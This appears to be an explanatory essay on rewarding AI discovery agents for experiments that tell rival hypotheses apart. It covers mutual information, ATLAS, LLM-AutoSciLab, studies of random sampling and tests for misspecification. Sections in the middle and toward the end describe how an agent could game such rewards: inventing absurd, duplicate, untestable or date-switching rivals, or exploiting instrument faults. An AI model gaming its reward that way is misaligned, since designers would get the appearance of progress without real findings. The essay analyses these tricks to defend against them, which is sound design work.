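Suppose rule B is true and rule A says only that the period is the same at every angle, without specifying its value. If the agent times swings only at 90 degrees, rule A fits perfectly with a period of 2.368 s, so *T* is zero. The best plan divides the timings equally between very small swings and 90-degree swings. The best-fitting period for rule A is then 2.187 s, which is off by 0.181 s at both angles. Using two angles also protects against a mistake about the equipment. A longer string could produce 2.368 s under rule A only if it were 39% longer, and timing the small swings would reveal that.

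*Optimal Discrimination Designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009) shows that when one rule extends the other by adding terms, a T-optimal plan gives the standard statistical test its best chance of detecting small additions. But the plan depends on the constants of the rule assumed to be true, and the experimenter usually doesn't know them. The plan may also use too few settings to estimate all the constants in the larger rule. In the paper's example, a straight line competes with the cubic 1 + *x* + *x*³ for *x* between −1 and 1. The best-fitting line misses the cubic by 1/4 at each of four points. Some T-optimal plans use only three of these points, which is enough to show that the line is wrong but too few to determine a cubic's four constants.

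Mutual information fixes the remaining fault in Box and Hill's score by calculating the expected gain itself instead of a bound:

*I* = *H*(result) − Σ *p*ᵢ *H*(result if rule *i* is true)

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the result while it doesn't know which rule is right, and the sum is how uncertain it would be, on average, if it knew. The information-gain bonus is the difference between the two, calculated from the rules' predictions.

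The table compares three of the scores for one swing. It assumes that rules A and B are equally likely and that both periods are known apart from timing error.

| Swing | Squared difference (s²) | Box–Hill score | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 0.0000009 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| 20 degrees | 0.00024 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 45 degrees | 0.0064 | 32 | almost 1 |
| 90 degrees | 0.131 | 650 | almost 1 |
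| 90 degrees, fan on | 0.131 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

A computer has to approximate mutual information even when every rival hypothesis predicts a bell curve, because that case has no exact formula. The approximation is quick for one pendulum but can take days for a large simulation. Olofsson and colleagues replace the usual entropy with a related measure, −log ∫ *p*(*y*)² d*y*, which has an exact formula for a mixture of bell curves.

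The choice of score also matters when there are many rivals. Suppose four equally likely rules form two pairs, and the rules within each pair make nearly the same predictions. Michalik and colleagues argued in 2010 that Box and Hill's score favours experiments that separate the two pairs but not the rules within them. Mutual information gives such an experiment one bit and gives two bits to an experiment that separates all four rules. Buzzi-Ferraris replied that eliminating half the rivals for certain can be more useful than casting a little doubt on each.

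### How many small swings equal one large one?

At 5 degrees the two predictions differ by 0.00095 s, less than a tenth of the timing error. A typical timing shifts even odds to only about 52:48 in favour of one hypothesis or the other, and one small swing yields about 0.0016 bits on average. Together, 600 small swings yield about 0.6 bits, rather than the roughly 1 bit that simple multiplication gives, because later swings partly repeat information from earlier ones. Matching one large swing, at 0.99 bits, takes about 3,500 small ones.

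Even then the evidence is weaker. Its strength grows with the square of the gap between predictions, so equaling a single 90-degree timing would take

(0.362 / 0.00095)² ≈ 140,000 small swings

and this assumes purely random timing errors. If the stopwatch reads a constant thousandth of a second too long, the average of many small swings will point to rule B whichever rule is true. The same fault at 90 degrees would be 360 times smaller than the gap.

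### Do designed experiments identify the right rule?

Olofsson and colleagues tested the statistical criteria on simulated chemistry problems with known answers. One problem had four candidate models of ammonia synthesis. Each run began with five measurements and allowed up to 40 more. The procedure identified the true model in 81 of 100 runs with experiments chosen by Box and Hill's score, in 87 with the researchers' own score, and in 2 with experiments chosen at random.

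The gap between designed and random experiments depends heavily on the stopping rule. Those runs stopped once one model's probability reached 99.9%. Another rule uses Akaike weights, which rise with a model's fit to the data and fall with each adjustable constant. With it, designed experiments succeeded in every run and random ones in 73 of 100, although the random runs needed about three times as many measurements on average. In this case the penalty for constants helped the right model, which had few of them. In a second problem, a procedure based on the same weights chose a wrong model in 37.6% of 500 runs. A designer who rewards an agent for eliminating rival models should therefore check how often the stopping rule eliminates the right model.

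Designed experiments also help less when two rival hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. In a problem about mixing fluids, Box and Hill's method needed an average of 4.4 extra experiments when the true model was easy to distinguish. When another model closely matched it, the average rose to 54.7, and a quarter of the runs were still undecided after 100.

### ATLAS: designing tests for unknown learning algorithms

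People wrote the rival hypotheses in those studies, but a discovery agent has to write its own. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system that does this in cognitive science, where it uses a learner's choices to work out how the learner learns.

The learner repeatedly picks one of two options and is either rewarded or not. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which choices would be rewarded on each trial. In each cycle, ATLAS trains 128 small neural networks to imitate the learner's behaviour so far. A penalty discourages unnecessary internal variables, so a person can read each network as a diagram of which quantities affect which others. ATLAS varies the strength of the penalty to get both simple and complex rivals, then picks a few, favouring those that predict held-out data well.

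It then looks for a reward table on which the chosen networks disagree. Each network generates simulated choices, and ATLAS calculates how likely these choices are according to that network and according to each rival. The score is

average over pairs of [log-likelihood under own network − log-likelihood under rival]

The search starts from a random table, flips one entry at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the score. It repeats this from 128 starting tables and runs the best table it finds.

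The researchers call this score an approximation to expected information gain. For bell-shaped predictions, it equals Box and Hill's formula with equal weights, up to a constant factor, so it can also keep growing after there is no more information to gain.

The resulting experiments look unlike those psychologists design. To tell a slow learner from a faster one, the search rewarded first one option, then both, then the other, then both again and finally the first. In all ten repetitions, it also withheld the same one reward in the middle of a block. The missing reward changes the faster learner's next choices more than the slow learner's.

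The researchers tested ATLAS on two simulated learners, a Q-learner and an actor-critic. The Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The actor-critic combines its preferences between the options with an estimate of how often it has recently been rewarded. They compared ATLAS with random reward tables and with a standard laboratory design in which the chance of reward drifts over time.

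| Experiments needed to recover the correct diagram in every run | Q-learner | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100 | 100 |
| Random rewards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard laboratory design | 1,000 | never |

This supports the claim that ATLAS needs an order of magnitude fewer experiments, at least for recovering the diagram, though the evidence comes from eight runs of ATLAS per learner. The advantage is smaller when measured by how closely the recovered network's internal states track the learner's. On that measure, 100 ATLAS experiments on the Q-learner matched 500 random ones, and the paper's abstract therefore claims a 5–10-fold improvement.

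The evidence that readable rivals matter is weaker. When the team used ordinary black-box networks to choose the experiments and readable ones only to analyze the data, performance fell only slightly, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Disagreement among reasonable predictors may be enough to pick good experiments, even if nobody can read the predictors. Both learners were computer programs that the readable networks can represent, but the networks may not be able to represent human and animal learners.

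### LLM-AutoSciLab: rivals written by language models

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, let language models write the rivals as formulas. A small model proposes formulas in batches. The software discards those that cannot run on the data and groups the rest by structure, ignoring the values of their constants. It stops asking for more when new batches no longer change the mix of structures much. A larger model then reads a summary and suggests where to experiment. Within those regions, the software picks points where the formulas disagree most:

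disagreement at *x* = standard deviation of log₁₀ *f*₁(*x*), …, log₁₀ *f*_K(*x*)

After each round, it fits the formulas to the enlarged dataset. Once fits to resampled data agree closely enough, it switches from telling rival formulas apart to refining the leading one.

This is close to Hunter and Reiner's criterion on a logarithmic scale. It counts every rival equally and ignores measurement error. The main tests used simulated measurements without noise, so they could not show whether ignoring measurement error was a problem. In separate tests with noise added, the system recovered fewer correct laws.

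On NewtonBench, whose tasks alter familiar physical laws, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the right form of the law in 67.6% of cases with 20 experiments each. The best other method recovered 24.5%. On a new set of gene-regulation problems, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the whole network of influences in 31.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative. Its performance dropped on all the benchmarks when the researchers removed the step that bases experiments on the rival formulas.

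The comparison on enzyme chemistry is less convincing. The paper reports 35.1% for LLM-AutoSciLab and 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design, which also chooses experiments on which hypotheses disagree, but takes those hypotheses from a fixed library written by people. These percentages correspond to 20 of 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 of 38 for Bayesian experimental design, so the two were apparently not tested on the same set. On easy tasks the fixed library did better, solving 7 of 9 against 5 of 9. LLM-AutoSciLab's lead comes from hard tasks, where it solved 9 of 21, but judging by its figures, the fixed library was tested on only three hard tasks and solved none. Language models plausibly help most when the library lacks the right mechanism, but three tasks are too few to show this.

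Kabra and colleagues claim that their system is 2–5 times as sample-efficient as its strongest competitors, but the factor in their appendix is only 1.3 against one established method for gene networks. According to the appendix, the notes passed to the language model can also include an interim formula's error against the true law "when available", and the system keeps an interim formula that scored clearly better on this measure. If this happened in the reported runs, the system had information that would not be available in a laboratory, where the true law is unknown.

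### Inventing rivals that are easy to beat

A reward for separating hypotheses creates a new problem when the agent also writes the hypotheses. Suppose it proposes rule C, under which every swing takes 1 s, and gives rules A and C even odds. Timing any swing will separate them, so another 5-degree swing earns one bit, as much as the 90-degree swing that compares A with B. The agent learns nothing from it, because its old data already ruled out C. Under Hunter and Reiner's score, the agent would earn even more by proposing a period of a million seconds.

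The total reward for information gain is normally limited to the agent's initial uncertainty. That limit fails if the agent can add hypotheses. After refuting C, it can propose another absurd rule and give it even odds, which raises the entropy back to one bit. It then refutes that rule and earns another bit of reward.

Duplicate hypotheses can also inflate a score. If the agent lists rule A ten times with trivial changes of wording, a sum over pairs compares rule B with all ten copies, and Hunter and Reiner's score at 90 degrees rises from 0.131 to 1.31 s². Grouping formulas by structure, as LLM-AutoSciLab does, would catch most of these copies.

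An agent can also write two rivals that differ only in a detail it can't test. Suppose one version of rule B adds a billionth of a second to every period. The agent would have to swing the pendulum for about 50 million years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A reward based on mutual information would be almost zero for such a test. But a designer who gives a fixed bonus for each distinction test, or rescales the scores so that the best available experiment always scores 1, would reward the agent for running such tests indefinitely.

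Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti offered a useful check for this in 1983. With two rules and only measurement error to consider, their score is

1 + (*f*_A − *f*_B)² / 2σ²

and a value close to 1 means that the experiment can't separate the rules. For rules A and B it is 1.005 at 5 degrees and about 655 at 90. A designer could refuse to pay for any pair whose score stays near 1 at every setting the apparatus allows.

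Neither ATLAS nor LLM-AutoSciLab tests whether an agent would learn these tricks, because neither trains its hypothesis-writing component to increase disagreement. The danger arises when a designer uses the same reward to train an agent both to write hypotheses and to test them.

### Making weak rivals worthless

The obvious defense is to weight each rival by its fit to past data. Rule C misses every existing timing by about 100 standard errors, so its probability is practically zero, and so is the reward for refuting it. Olofsson and colleagues mention several ways to set the weights. A designer can use updated probabilities, as Box and Hill did, use Akaike weights, or give full weight to every rule that passes a test of fit and none to the rest.

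ATLAS offers some evidence on how much the weighting matters when nobody is gaming the score. It found no significant overall difference between picking networks at random, picking only the best ones, and favoring the better ones. At 50 experiments, random picking was ahead of the default. But all those networks had trained on the same data, so none was as bad as rule C, and the result is weak evidence about rivals designed to lose.

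Refitting rivals before comparing them, as in T-optimality, catches rules that are wrong only because of a badly chosen constant. If rule C is that the period is constant, and the agent has to fit that constant to the data, the constant becomes 2.006 s. Rule C is then the same as rule A, and their apparent disagreement disappears.

Both defenses fail against a rival built to match the existing data. Rule D agrees with rule A on every swing until noon today, so it fits the existing data equally well, but it predicts 5 s for every swing after that. The first swing after noon refutes it, and the agent can then write a new version that changes at one o'clock. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of rule famous with the word "grue", which means green before some date and blue afterwards.) Refitting would help if the 5 s counted as an adjustable constant, but the agent decides which numbers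 in its rule are adjustable.

To stop this, the designer has to control the starting probabilities. A rule with an arbitrary break at noon takes longer to state than one without, so a fixed penalty on length could give rule D a probability of 1 in 1,000. The reward for refuting it would then be about 0.011 bits. However, the penalty also lowers the reward for testing rules that are complicated and true, and the agent can still collect many small rewards by inventing many rules.

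Having another system propose the rivals more directly removes the incentive to write weak ones, provided that system doesn't share the experimenter's reward. ATLAS already divides the work this way, since its networks train to imitate behavior with few internal variables while a separate search looks for disagreement. If the designer also trains the proposer, its reward needs the same care, because rewarding it whenever the experimenter refutes one of its rivals would restore the incentive to write weak ones. If the proposer never proposes rule B, the agent may still have no disagreement worth testing. Choosing experiments by disagreement can also do worse than choosing at random when all the rivals are wrong.

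A stricter method subtracts any uncertainty the agent adds from its reward. Proposing rule D at even odds with rule A raises the entropy by one bit, so the agent loses one bit of reward. Refuting D returns that bit, leaving no net gain. But proposing rule B also loses the agent one bit, and the 90-degree swing that confirms B only returns it. An agent that found the correct rule would therefore earn no more than one that wrote nonsense about noon. A designer who uses this method needs a separate reward for proposing a rival that survives the test.

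## What happens when none of the rival hypotheses is right?

A distinction test can only help the agent choose among the hypotheses it already has. If none of them is true (misspecification), they may disagree about a minor point while making the same mistake about something important. A reward for telling them apart then leads the agent to investigate the minor point.

Suppose the pendulum agent has not thought of rule B. In both of its hypotheses, the release angle has no effect on the period. They differ only in how the period grows with the string's length, which is to the power 0.5 in rule A and 0.45 in the rival. With a 1 m string, both predict 2.006 s at every angle. With a 2 m string, they predict 2.837 s and 2.740 s, a difference of almost ten times the timing error. A reward for information gain gives the agent about one bit for changing the string, but nothing for a 90-degree swing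 on the 1 m string, where both hypotheses are wrong by 0.362 s. After one timing with the longer string, the agent is practically certain of rule A, and no further experiment brings any reward.

Research usually starts with no correct hypothesis on the agent's list, because if there were one, the agent would only have to pick it out.

### A narrow peak in an unmeasured gap

In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, a simulated system with three inputs and asked them to find the equation for its output. The output rose and then leveled off as the first input increased, fell smoothly as the second increased, and did not depend on the third. It also had a narrow peak in a band covering 7% of the second input's range. The peak raised the output by up to 31 times the measurement error inside the band and by less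 than twice the error outside it. Each trial began with measurements at four conditions, all outside the band, so the starting data showed only the smooth decline.

A trial lasted 12 rounds. In each round the model saw every measurement so far and the best equations, proposed up to three new equations and chose two new conditions to measure. Software fitted the equations and ranked them by the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

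BIC = χ² + *k* ln *N*

Here χ² is the sum of squared errors in units of the measurement noise, *k* is the number of adjustable constants and *N* is the number of measurements. A trial counted as solved if the top equation predicted new points about as well as the noise allows. Both models ran on the same 32 trials, each with the peak in a different place. Cang compared them with two methods that choose experiments without using equations. One picks values of the second input at random, and the other, bisection, always measures the middle of the widest unmeasured gap in that input.

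| | Trials with a measurement inside the band | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Random choice | 82% expected | no equations fitted |
| Bisection | 32 of 32 | no equations fitted |

The ranking explains much of this. A peak needs three extra constants, for its height, center and width. After five rounds there are 28 measurements, so the penalty for those constants is 3 ln 28, or about 10. Without a measurement in the band, adding the peak does not improve the fit. In one trial Sonnet 5.5 measured the edge of the band in round 5, where the peak added only 1.6 times the measurement error. Two readings of that size can lower χ² by about 5, which is only about half the penalty.

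Smooth curves therefore ranked highest. They were steepest where the second input was near zero, so small differences in their constants produced the largest disagreement there. Before each model first measured inside the band, the top three equations disagreed most there in only 0.8% of rounds for Sonnet 5.5 and 2% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

Cang also measured how closely each model followed this disagreement by dividing the disagreement at the chosen experiment by the largest disagreement at any experiment it could have chosen. The median was 0.92 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 0.48 for Sonnet 5.5. In a typical round, GPT-6.1-Sol's leading equations differed by at most 0.68 times the error of a single measurement, so it was using its experiments to compare equations it could hardly tell apart.

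To see what the successful runs did, Cang added 32 more trials with Sonnet 5.5. Of the 64 trials in total, 32 reached the band, and 11 of those ended with the right equation. The model solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three different positions inside the band, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. It also had to get there early. It solved nine of the 11 trials in which a strong signal (at least ten times the noise) arrived by round 9, and none of the eight in which the signal came later.

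A comparison of two models is weak evidence about the effect of following disagreement, because Cang didn't instruct either model to follow it and the models differed in other ways. GPT-6.1-Sol put 70% of its measurements at exactly 0 or 2 on the second input and proposed no new equation in 52 rounds. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded partly because it favored whole numbers. It reached 19 of the 23 bands that contained a whole number and none of the nine that didn't. The location of the equations' disagreement is better evidence. The band covers 7% of the range but held the largest disagreement in at most 2% of rounds, so an agent that always measured where these equations disagreed most would have searched the band less often than one that chose points at random.

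Random choice alone doesn't solve the problem either. When a run makes 24 random measurements, three or more fall inside the band only about 23% of the time, which is roughly the share of trials that Sonnet 5.5 solved. Cang recommends spreading the early experiments across wide gaps, then concentrating on whatever looks anomalous.

### Experiments chosen at random

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) make a more sweeping case against hypothesis-driven experiments in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. They simulated communities of scientists studying an artificial world made of 2 to 30 clusters of points in 20 or 100 dimensions. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that had to compress and then reconstruct the observations. To run an experiment, a scientist fixed the value of one dimension, and the simulation drew the other values from the world's distribution.

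The communities used different strategies to choose experiments. Confirmation meant sampling near an old observation that the theory explained well, and falsification near one it explained badly. Disagreement meant sampling near an observation for which two scientists' theories made different predictions. Novelty meant sampling far from all earlier observations. The researchers compared each strategy with random choice over 9,060 simulations. The table gives each strategy's error minus the error from random choice, in the simulation's own units, so a negative number means the strategy had a smaller error.

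| Strategy | Error on the community's own data | Error on the whole artificial world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Communities that chose their observations at random produced the best theories of the world. Those that chose by confirmation, disagreement or falsification explained their own data better than the random ones did, because they had collected a narrower and easier set of observations. Fit to their own data was the only measure they had, so they appeared to be succeeding. Training every theory beforehand on up to 100 random observations did not change the ranking.

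The journal *Collective Intelligence* published a version of the study in February 2026. *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, the research center where Dubova works, includes her caution that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

Several features of the simulation favored random choice. The final examination drew points from the whole world in proportion to how common they were, and random experiments produce nearly the same kind of sample. In real research, one rare observation can matter more than a thousand representative ones. The simulation also used a weak version of the disagreement strategy, one that only sampled near values already observed, so the pendulum agent could not have used it to jump from 10 degrees to 90.

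*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, 2023) used a setting closer to ordinary psychology. Four published models of human behavior served as the ground truth. The theory was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula for the probability of a choice, which could reproduce each model's main effects but not its exact workings. After ten starting conditions, the software ran 50 cycles of ten experiments each, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for every combination of sampling strategy and behavioral model.

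Random choice again did better in most cases, which the researchers attribute to the narrow range of conditions that the other strategies sampled. On a model of how people sort objects into categories, a strategy that picked the conditions where two regressions disagreed most did significantly worse than random choice. A falsification strategy used a small network, trained on the theory's past errors, to predict where the next error would be largest. It beat random choice on a model of how people choose between lotteries but lost to it on the sorting task, so the best strategy depends on what the agent is studying.

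A common objection to random search is that it fails in large spaces. Cang's band covered 7% of the range of one input. If the peak had also occupied only 7% of the range of each of the other two inputs, it would have filled about 0.03% of the space. The chance of hitting it with 24 random experiments would have been under 1% instead of 82%, and getting back to 82% would have taken about 5,000 experiments. Random choice still did best in Dubova's worlds, which had up to 100 dimensions, but her scientists controlled one dimension at a time and the world filled in the rest with typical values. They never had to find a small region by setting every input themselves, as a chemist choosing temperature, solvent and catalyst does.

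### Why disagreement won elsewhere

In the ATLAS tests on simulated learners, experiments chosen by disagreement beat random ones. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for disagreement when software had to find a missing mechanism in simulated systems that change over time. With 32 experiments, the software recovered the exact mechanism in 57.75% of 400 systems when it chose experiments by disagreement, and in 47% when it spread them evenly.

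| | Could the hypotheses match the truth? | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Dubova and colleagues | No, only a compressed version of it | Random choice |
| Musslick and colleagues | Only roughly | Random choice, in most cases |
| Cang | Yes, but the ranking kept peaks out until a measurement hit one | Random choice and bisection, at reaching the peak |
| ATLAS | Yes | Disagreement |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, after a revision | Disagreement, over evenly spread experiments |

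Disagreement did well when the agent could actually include a correct or nearly correct hypothesis among the rivals. Cang's trials show that being able to write the correct equation is not enough, since both language models could have proposed a peak at any time but almost never did before measuring one. ATLAS had two further advantages over Dubova's disagreement strategy: it trained a fresh set of networks in every cycle, and it searched the whole space of possible experiments from random starting points, while her scientists stayed close to old observations. Any of these differences could explain part of the result, because no study changed one while holding the others fixed.

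An agent doesn't know whether any of its hypotheses can match the truth, so it can't use the middle column of that table. It can only look for signs that none of them do.

### Effort spent on settled questions

Ranking experiments by how much the hypotheses disagree can waste effort even when one of the hypotheses is right. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) considers hypotheses that differ over *d* coefficients, where earlier experiments have settled all but *k*. In each candidate experiment, each coefficient makes the hypotheses' predictions differ by some amount. An agent that ranks experiments by total disagreement adds up the squares of these amounts over all *d* coefficients, including the settled ones.

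If the candidates are random, with no tendency to depend on one coefficient more than another, the expected share of the chosen experiment's disagreement that falls on open questions is

*k* / *d*

Choosing the candidate with the largest total disagreement does not increase the useful share, because the size of the total is unrelated to how it divides. Half the disagreement is useful when one coefficient out of two is open, and about 7% is useful when one out of 15 is open. Shah and Kartik also prove that as *d* grows, the probability that an agent with *n* candidates fails to pick the most useful experiment for the open questions approaches 1 − 1/*n*, the same as for blind guessing.

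The researchers' simulations fit the law only when *d* is small. With one of 15 coefficients open, the measured share was 16.5%, more than twice the predicted 6.7%, although they describe the match as tight. An exact law shouldn't be off by that much, so the simulated experiments may not have met its assumptions. Real experiments certainly don't meet them, since chemists and physicists design apparatus to depend on some quantities more than others.

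The law also explains less than it seems to. In a simulated chain of reactions with eight coefficients, each method chose among eight candidate experiments, one of which was best. Choosing by disagreement found the best experiment in 2% of trials, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A score that ignored the settled coefficients also found it in 2%. Expected information gain found it in 63%, and the researchers' preferred score, which weights each open coefficient by how uncertain it still is, found it in 65%. A designer can therefore avoid most of this waste by using expected information gain, but that doesn't help with misspecification, because information gain counts only uncertainty among the hypotheses on the list.

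### Refusing to choose a hypothesis

For misspecification, Shah and Kartik add a rule that lets the system decline to name any hypothesis. After each experiment it fits every hypothesis in its library and calculates

ρ = (misfit of the best hypothesis) / (size of the measured features)

The designer sets a limit on ρ using cases where the library is adequate, so that about 95% of those cases stay below it. The system may name its best hypothesis only if ρ is within the limit and that hypothesis beats the runner-up by at least 2 BIC points. If ρ later rises above the limit, the system withdraws the claim.

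They tested the rule on models of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. In three scenarios, the true mechanism was missing from the library. Each time, the system named a wrong model within the first two rounds and withdrew it when ρ passed the limit of 0.25. In a control scenario, the library contained the right kind of model, and the system kept its answer. A measure of the uncertainty in the best model's predictions did not flag a problem in any of the scenarios, because a wrong model's predictions can have very low uncertainty.

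Three failures and one control are very few cases, and the result is sensitive to the limit on ρ. The final values of ρ for the missing mechanisms were 0.26, 0.325 and 0.34, so the system accepts one wrong model at a limit of 0.30 and all three at 0.35.

Shah and Kartik also applied a version of the rule to 40 successes reported by A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials. Later manual analysis found four inconclusive, and the rule flagged all four. It also flagged four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed, so half of its flags were false alarms. A simpler check of how much of each sample was not the intended material flagged the same numbers in each group.

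Adding "none of these" to the list as one more hypothesis with its own probability does not reliably solve this problem, because using Bayes' rule requires giving it a prediction too. Suppose the pendulum agent gives "none of these" a 10% chance and spreads its prediction evenly between 0 and 4 s. A single 5-degree swing timed at 2.006 s multiplies the odds of rule A against "none of these" by about 160. After a few small swings, the agent has practically ruled out that its list is incomplete, without having tried the angles where the list fails.

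### Testing the whole set of hypotheses

Ma and colleagues prove that an agent can stay in this position forever. In their example, the agent's model has the first of two experiments return an unknown constant plus noise, and the second return zero plus noise. In reality the second returns something other than zero. Repeating the first experiment always earns some information about the constant:

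½ ln(1 + *v*/σ²)

where *v* is the remaining variance of the agent's estimate and σ² is the variance of the noise. This shrinks with every repetition but never reaches zero. The second experiment earns exactly zero, because under the agent's model its result has nothing to do with the constant. An agent that picks the best-paying experiment at each step never runs it.

Their system therefore tests the whole set of hypotheses at once. A set here means one form of equation with all the values its constants could take. The system proposes a change to the equation, such as an added force or a delay, together with an experiment where the change would show. The changed equation commits itself to a prediction before each result. After *n* results, the system compares the two:

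*E* = (probability the changed equation gave to the results) / (highest probability any member of the current set gives to them)

The system rejects the current set when *E* reaches 40. It chooses the set's constants after seeing the results, which favors the set, but one choice has to fit all the results together. If the true equation is in the set, the chance that *E* ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, so the system can check after every experiment without raising the risk of a false alarm. The limit rises to 120 for the next set, then 240, and so on, which keeps the total risk of wrongly rejecting a correct set below 5%.

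On the pendulum, suppose the current set is every rule in which the period is the same at all angles, and the proposed change is rule B. As with T-optimality, swings at 90 degrees alone can't provide evidence against the set, but one swing at 5 degrees and one at 90 raise *E* far above 40. In the researchers' tests, recovery of the missing mechanism fell from 89.5% to 70.5% when they scored candidate experiments with constants refitted separately for each, instead of using one choice of constants for all of them.

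The full system reached that 89.5% with 32 experiments. A version that used the same test but chose changes and experiments independently reached 79.5%, and LLM-AutoSciLab reached 76.25%. A simpler design that revised the equation whenever the misfit looked large reached 62%. It also revised 6.8% of the equations that needed no revision, compared with 1.9% for the full system. This suggests that misfit is a more useful signal when the agent also has to name an alternative that predicts better.

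The researchers then gave the system 200 cases whose true mechanism it could not express, such as a sudden switch or a dependence on the path taken. It rejected its current set of hypotheses in 92.5% of them. In 88% it correctly reported that none of its available changes was adequate, and in 5.5% it settled on a wrong equation. Evenly spread experiments followed by a similar check led to the correct report in only 42% of cases. All these cases were simulations with well-behaved noise, and the software can report that a mechanism is missing but cannot invent it.

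### How much of the budget to reserve

The evidence supports reserving some experiments that no current hypothesis recommends, but it doesn't support any particular share, because none of these researchers varied the share to see what worked best. The 10% used in two of the studies is a convention, and its results were mixed. Ma and colleagues succeeded with a selection rule that gave 10% of the weight to covering the range of possible experiments. Dubova's communities made 10% of their choices at random, after ten random observations at the start, and still ended up with worse theories than communities that chose entirely at random.

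Setting the reserve as a percentage of the budget may be wrong, because the number of experiments it takes to find an unexpected feature depends on how narrow the feature is, not on the total budget. With one input, 14 evenly spaced measurements are enough to hit any band that covers 7% of the range, while it takes 23 random ones for an 80% chance. Fourteen experiments would have been more than half the budget of 24 in Cang's trials, but only 1.4% of a budget of 1,000. The designer should therefore calculate the reserve from the smallest feature worth finding, with closer spacing if a hit near the feature's edge would be too faint to notice.

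The number grows quickly, to 196 for two inputs and 2,744 for three. Nobody can cover a space with twenty inputs this way, so the designer must choose a few and leave the rest to theory or chance. A wrong choice brings back the blind spot. For example, the pendulum agent would have missed rule B if its designer had reserved experiments for string length and air temperature but not for the release angle.

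The order of experiments also matters, because the agent needs some left over to follow up a surprise. In 30 of Cang's 32 trials, bisection reached the band within six rounds, which would have left half the budget for measuring the peak's shape.

### Paying for misfit

A reserve does little good if the agent earns no reward for noticing that its hypotheses have failed. Rewarding the agent for naming the best hypothesis on a list discourages it from saying that none of them fits. The designer can correct this by also rewarding the agent for demonstrating a misfit, for example when *E* passes its limit.

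An agent could game this reward by starting with hypotheses it knows are bad and then rejecting them. The designer should fix the starting set, include the best published rules in it and reward each rejection only once. The agent could also get *E* past its limit by exploiting an instrument fault, since every prediction includes assumptions about the apparatus. The OPERA neutrinos appeared to arrive six standard deviations early because of a loose cable. A changed theory that predicted exactly that arrival time would have had an *E* of about 66 million. Independent equipment must reproduce the misfit before the agent gets the reward, as it must for a boundary violation.

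As with boundary violations, the agent should get as large a reward when its hypotheses pass a sufficiently precise test in the reserved region as when they fail. Neither reward gives the agent a reason to propose a better hypothesis to replace the rejected ones.

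## How can a reward favour bold hypotheses without favouring wild guesses?

An agent that has rejected every hypothesis on its list needs a reason to propose a better one, preferably one that makes a definite prediction. Almost no measurement could refute the vague claim that the pendulum's period depends in some way on the release angle. Rule B predicts a period of 2.368 s at 90 degrees, so a single timing could refute it. A designer wants to reward rule B more than the vague claim, without rewarding precise numbers the agent has made up.

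### Popper's risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for definite claims. In *Science* (1957), he recalls that he had worked since 1919 on when a theory counts as scientific. *What makes a good theory?* sets out his answer. He argues that almost any theory has confirmations if one looks for them, so they should count only if they come from risky predictions, meaning predictions we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. He adds that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better it is.

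The more a claim rules out, the less probable it is before testing. "All planets move in ellipses" can't be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because it is false if Mars doesn't move in an ellipse, and it could also be false because of another planet. Popper concluded that scientists don't aim for probable theories, and he denied that evidence could make a theory probable at all.

King thinks Popper was wrong about this, since evidence often raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without settling whether it is true. But King agrees that risky predictions are valuable, and explains why with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result under the hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. A successful risky prediction has a large Bayes factor because the result was improbable under the rival.

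### A reward for beating the background

A designer can turn this into a reward by taking the logarithm of the Bayes factor and using existing knowledge as the rival:

reward = ln *p*(result, given the hypothesis) − ln *p*(result, given background knowledge)

Suppose the background for a 90-degree swing is only that the period lies between 0 and 4 s, with every value equally likely. The hypothesis that the period is between 2 and 4 s excludes half the possibilities and earns ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the measured period is 2.37 s. Rule B excludes nearly all of them and earns about 4.6 nats on average. If the measured period had been 3 s, the vague hypothesis would still have earned 0.69 nats, but rule B would have lost thousands of nats.

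Suppose a result either happens or doesn't, and the hypothesis gives it a probability of 50% while background knowledge gives it 2%.

| | Hypothesis | Background | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result occurs | 50% | 2% | ln(0.50/0.02) = 3.22 |
| It does not occur | 50% | 98% | ln(0.50/0.98) = −0.67 |

If the hypothesis is right, the agent's expected reward is 0.5 × 3.22 − 0.5 × 0.67, or about 1.27 nats. If the background is right, the result occurs only 2% of the time, so the agent can expect to lose about 0.60 nats. In general, when the background is right, no hypothesis that disagrees with it has a positive expected reward.

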